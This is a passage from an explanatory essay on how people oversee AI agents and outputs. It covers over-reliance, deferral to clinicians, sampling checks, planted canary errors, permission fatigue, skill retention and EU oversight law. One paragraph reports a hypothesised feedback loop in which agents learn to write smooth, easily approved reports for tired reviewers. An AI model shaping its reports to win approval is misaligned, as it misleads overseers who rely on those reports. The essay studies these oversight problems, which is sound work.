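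Sources can also make answers easier to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. The benefit presumably depends on whether people open the sources. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that some users take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and having many citations did not prevent the lawyers' mistake in *Mata*. Showing the cited passage next to the claim would reduce the check to a few seconds of reading.

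Another option is to leave part of the work to the user. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Giving them only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. An AI that asks questions instead of giving answers also leaves part of the work to the user.

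An AI can also show how sure it is. In the meal experiment, people who saw a percentage showing how sure the AI was whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only explanations. Wording may matter more than numbers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing.

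A general warning that AI makes mistakes cannot help people choose between two outputs, but it may make them less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Warnings had this effect in three experiments on medical decisions reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026).

### Deciding in advance who handles what

All these remedies require a person to judge every output. An organisation can instead measure where its AI is reliable and sort the cases before anyone sees them. The best evidence for this approach comes from breast screening.

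In the Swedish trial MASAI, which Heydari describes, two radiologists read every scan in one arm, as was usual. In the other arm, an AI helped to decide whether each scan needed one reader or two. This reduced the reading workload by 44.3%, with a similar rate of cancer detection. Later follow-up found that screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. The AI also helped the radiologists to find suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans. It also doesn't show how years of such work would affect radiologists' skills.

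A more elaborate approach is to train a system to decide when to hand a case to a person. It needs past cases that include the AI's output, the person's decision and the right answer. For a new case *x*, it hands over when

chance that the person is right on *x* > chance that the AI is right on *x*

An AI's uncertainty is not enough reason to hand a case to a person, because the person may do even worse on it. A designer can add a margin to account for the person's time.

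Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system of this kind in "Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians" (2023). On past records from British breast screening, it reduced false alarms by 25% and doctors' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers. But the doctors had read those scans as part of their ordinary work. Doctors who receive only the cases an AI defers see a different mix, get less routine practice, and may not stay as accurate as the records suggest. The statistical rule that Kong and colleagues applied to ChatBench, with mixed results, is a simpler method of the same type.

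Sorting is harder with agents. Mammograms are much alike, but the analyst at the ministry may ask for a regression on Monday and a literature review on Tuesday, and have too few tasks of either kind to measure the agent's reliability.

### How many outputs to check

Anyone who wants to measure reliability has to check a sample of outputs, and small samples reveal little. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong and the analyst checks *n* of them, chosen at random. If errors occur independently,

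chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With ten checks the chance is 40%, and with 20 it is 64%. She needs 59 checks to reach 95%, or 299 if only 1% of outputs are wrong. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the error rate.

By the same arithmetic, an analyst who has checked ten outputs and found no errors can't confidently rule out an error rate of 25%. The rate remains uncertain even when she does find errors. If three of 59 outputs are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

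These figures assume that she recognises every error she looks at. If she notices only one in five, roughly the share of wrong advice that the puzzle solvers noticed, an error rate of 5% looks to her like 1%, and she needs 299 checks instead of 59. She would therefore do better to test the agent on cases with settled answers, such as past analyses that colleagues have thoroughly reviewed. The cases should be private, because a model may have learned the answers to public ones in training.

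Unevenness can make checking easier if she knows which tasks the agent tends to get wrong. If all the errors fall in one fifth of her tasks, those tasks go wrong 25% of the time, and 11 checks among them are enough. She would have to start again after each new version of the agent, since it may fail at different tasks.

Employers can also test reviewers by planting errors in the agent's work and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Studies of visual search provide some support. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments,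 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people better at finding rare ones.

Planting errors might keep reviewers alert in a similar way, but a convincing flaw in a long report is much harder to make than a picture of a tool. Obvious flaws would train reviewers to look for the wrong thing. Someone also has to remove each planted error before the work goes out.

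### Fewer requests and smaller jobs

Agents usually ask for permission as they go to give their users control, but users may not have time to read every request properly. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests in a day and three of them matter. Reading them all properly, at a minute each, would take five hours. A user with half an hour to spare has six seconds per request. Since a careful reading would find nothing 99 times out of 100, she learns to click yes.

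*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, compares this to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. "Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue" (Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern with computerised reminders. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

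Tomašev and colleagues therefore want friction to depend on the stakes. An agent would do routine, reversible work without asking, but stop to ask a person for approval or reasons when an action is uncertain, important or hard to undo. It would have access only to what the task needs, and only until the task ends, and would give any agent it delegates to even less access. If such rules settled 290 of the 300 requests, the user would have three minutes for each of the other ten. This helps only if the three requests that matter are among those ten, because no person reviews the rest.

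Their other main proposal is to decide how to check each piece of work before delegating it. If a task is too vague or too hard to verify, the person (or a supervising agent) splits it into smaller parts until each part has a test. The analyst could delegate "calculate average employment by region" because a program can confirm the totals. "Find the effect of the minimum wage" has no such test, but splitting it exposes the untestable choices, such as whether to study teenagers or adults, which she can make herself. The models' success with precise instructions on the child-welfare task gives this proposal some support. But some choices appear only after work has begun, for example when a region turns out to have missing data.

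To help people check an agent's work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that the interface prompt them to state the assumption their approval rests on. They also want agents to finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, which makes related changes easier to judge.

Showing changes together also risks making it too easy to accept them all. Tao and colleagues point out that writing assistants often list their suggestions and offer to apply all of them, so users can accept everything with one click but need many to choose among them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. Rejecting one change in a batch should therefore be as easy as accepting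 it.

Neither paper tests its proposals. The table lists the main ones with the evidence discussed here.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Users record their own choices before seeing the agent's | Tests on single pieces of advice, with mixed results |
| The interface asks about the assumptions behind a plan | One experiment, with no clear gain over asking nothing |
| The agent asks only about risky or irreversible actions | Untested |
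| Users split work until each part has a test | Untested as a method, though precise instructions helped in one task |
| Employers track how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree | Untested as a way to improve decisions |
| Employers track whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | Untested, and new in Mitchell and colleagues' paper |
| Developers track whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | Untested, and new in Mitchell and colleagues' paper |
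| Employers plant errors in the agent's work | Indirect support from visual search |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the tracking proposals also have drawbacks. Tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and a measure loses its value once people know they are judged by it. A reviewer who knows her employer times her reviews can leave a review open on her screen while she takes a break.

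The last tracking proposal comes from a worry about training. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever reports are smooth and easy to skim, training will push agents to write more of them. This is plausible because people already rate some of the riskier conversations with chatbots more highly. But Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential feedback loop and don't claim to have observed it.

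### Keeping skills in use

Both papers recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends the same and compares knowledge workers with pilots, who have to keep flying by hand. In 2013 the American aviation regulator formally encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand.

Research on pilots suggests that the thinking involved in flying needs practice more than the physical handling does. For "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without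 a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

This pattern is discouraging for people who supervise agents, because their job depends almost entirely on the second kind of skill. It also suggests that staying mentally involved while the system runs may protect some of that skill, although the sample was only 16 pilots and mind-wandering may be a sign of something else.

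Practice seems to matter for handling the aircraft too. In "Flying the Needles" (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since pilots were not randomly assigned to routes.

Anderson and colleagues' "Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills" (2019) randomly assigned nurses to practise resuscitation on a dummy every one, three, six or 12 months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 15% of those who practised once a year. Only 26 nurses completed the monthly schedule, about half as many as in each of the other groups, so the most committed nurses may be overrepresented in the monthly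 group. The trial also concerned a skill that nurses seldom use, and no automated system did the job for them between sessions.

These studies make scheduled practice a sensible precaution for people who use agents, but they don't show how much practice an analyst would need. The immediate loss of accuracy is easier to work out. Suppose she gets 90% of decisions right with the agent and 70% without it. If she does one task in ten alone, her average falls to 88%. She can recover much of that loss by running the agent on the same task after she has finished and comparing the two answers before sending anything. She also gets a spot check on the agent and a record of what she thought before she saw its answer.

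Tomašev and colleagues propose a system for junior staff that would track what each person can do, give them tasks slightly beyond it, and withdraw the AI's help as they improve. Unlike practice sessions for experts, this would address the problem of people who never learn a skill.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, overrule them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

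These duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that lawmakers have moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Much everyday work with agents, probably including the analyst's report on the minimum wage, isn't on the high-risk list.

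Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that another law permits. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human review the case and contest the outcome.

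### Whether a required check can be empty

An organisation could satisfy the wording of such rules by paying someone to click "approve". In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that requiring it can make matters worse by making a flawed system look safe and giving the organisation someone to blame. Tomašev and colleagues share the concern about blame and use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the liability without having real control.

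The earlier experiments on wrong advice support much of this objection. A law that requires overseers to be aware of automation bias doesn't make them better at noticing errors, just as training in AI didn't protect the doctors who received faulty advice.

One reply is that the law already requires more than a human signature. The World Economic Forum article cites regulators' view that a token review doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the evidence. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

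That reply works only if somebody can tell a real review from a token one. Planted errors would be better evidence of this than the rate of disagreement, because they show what a reviewer does when the system is wrong. A reviewer who agrees with an excellent system 99% of the time may be doing her job perfectly. Similarly, Green himself wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to do without the algorithm if they can't.

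Some reasons for a human check also have nothing to do with average accuracy. A person who has lost a job or a loan may need someone who can listen to facts the system never received, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. A reviewer can do this for the few people who object, even if she would lower accuracy by second-guessing every case. She needs enough time for each objection and the power to reverse the result. An employer can provide these more easily than it can keep a reviewer vigilant over thousands of correct outputs.
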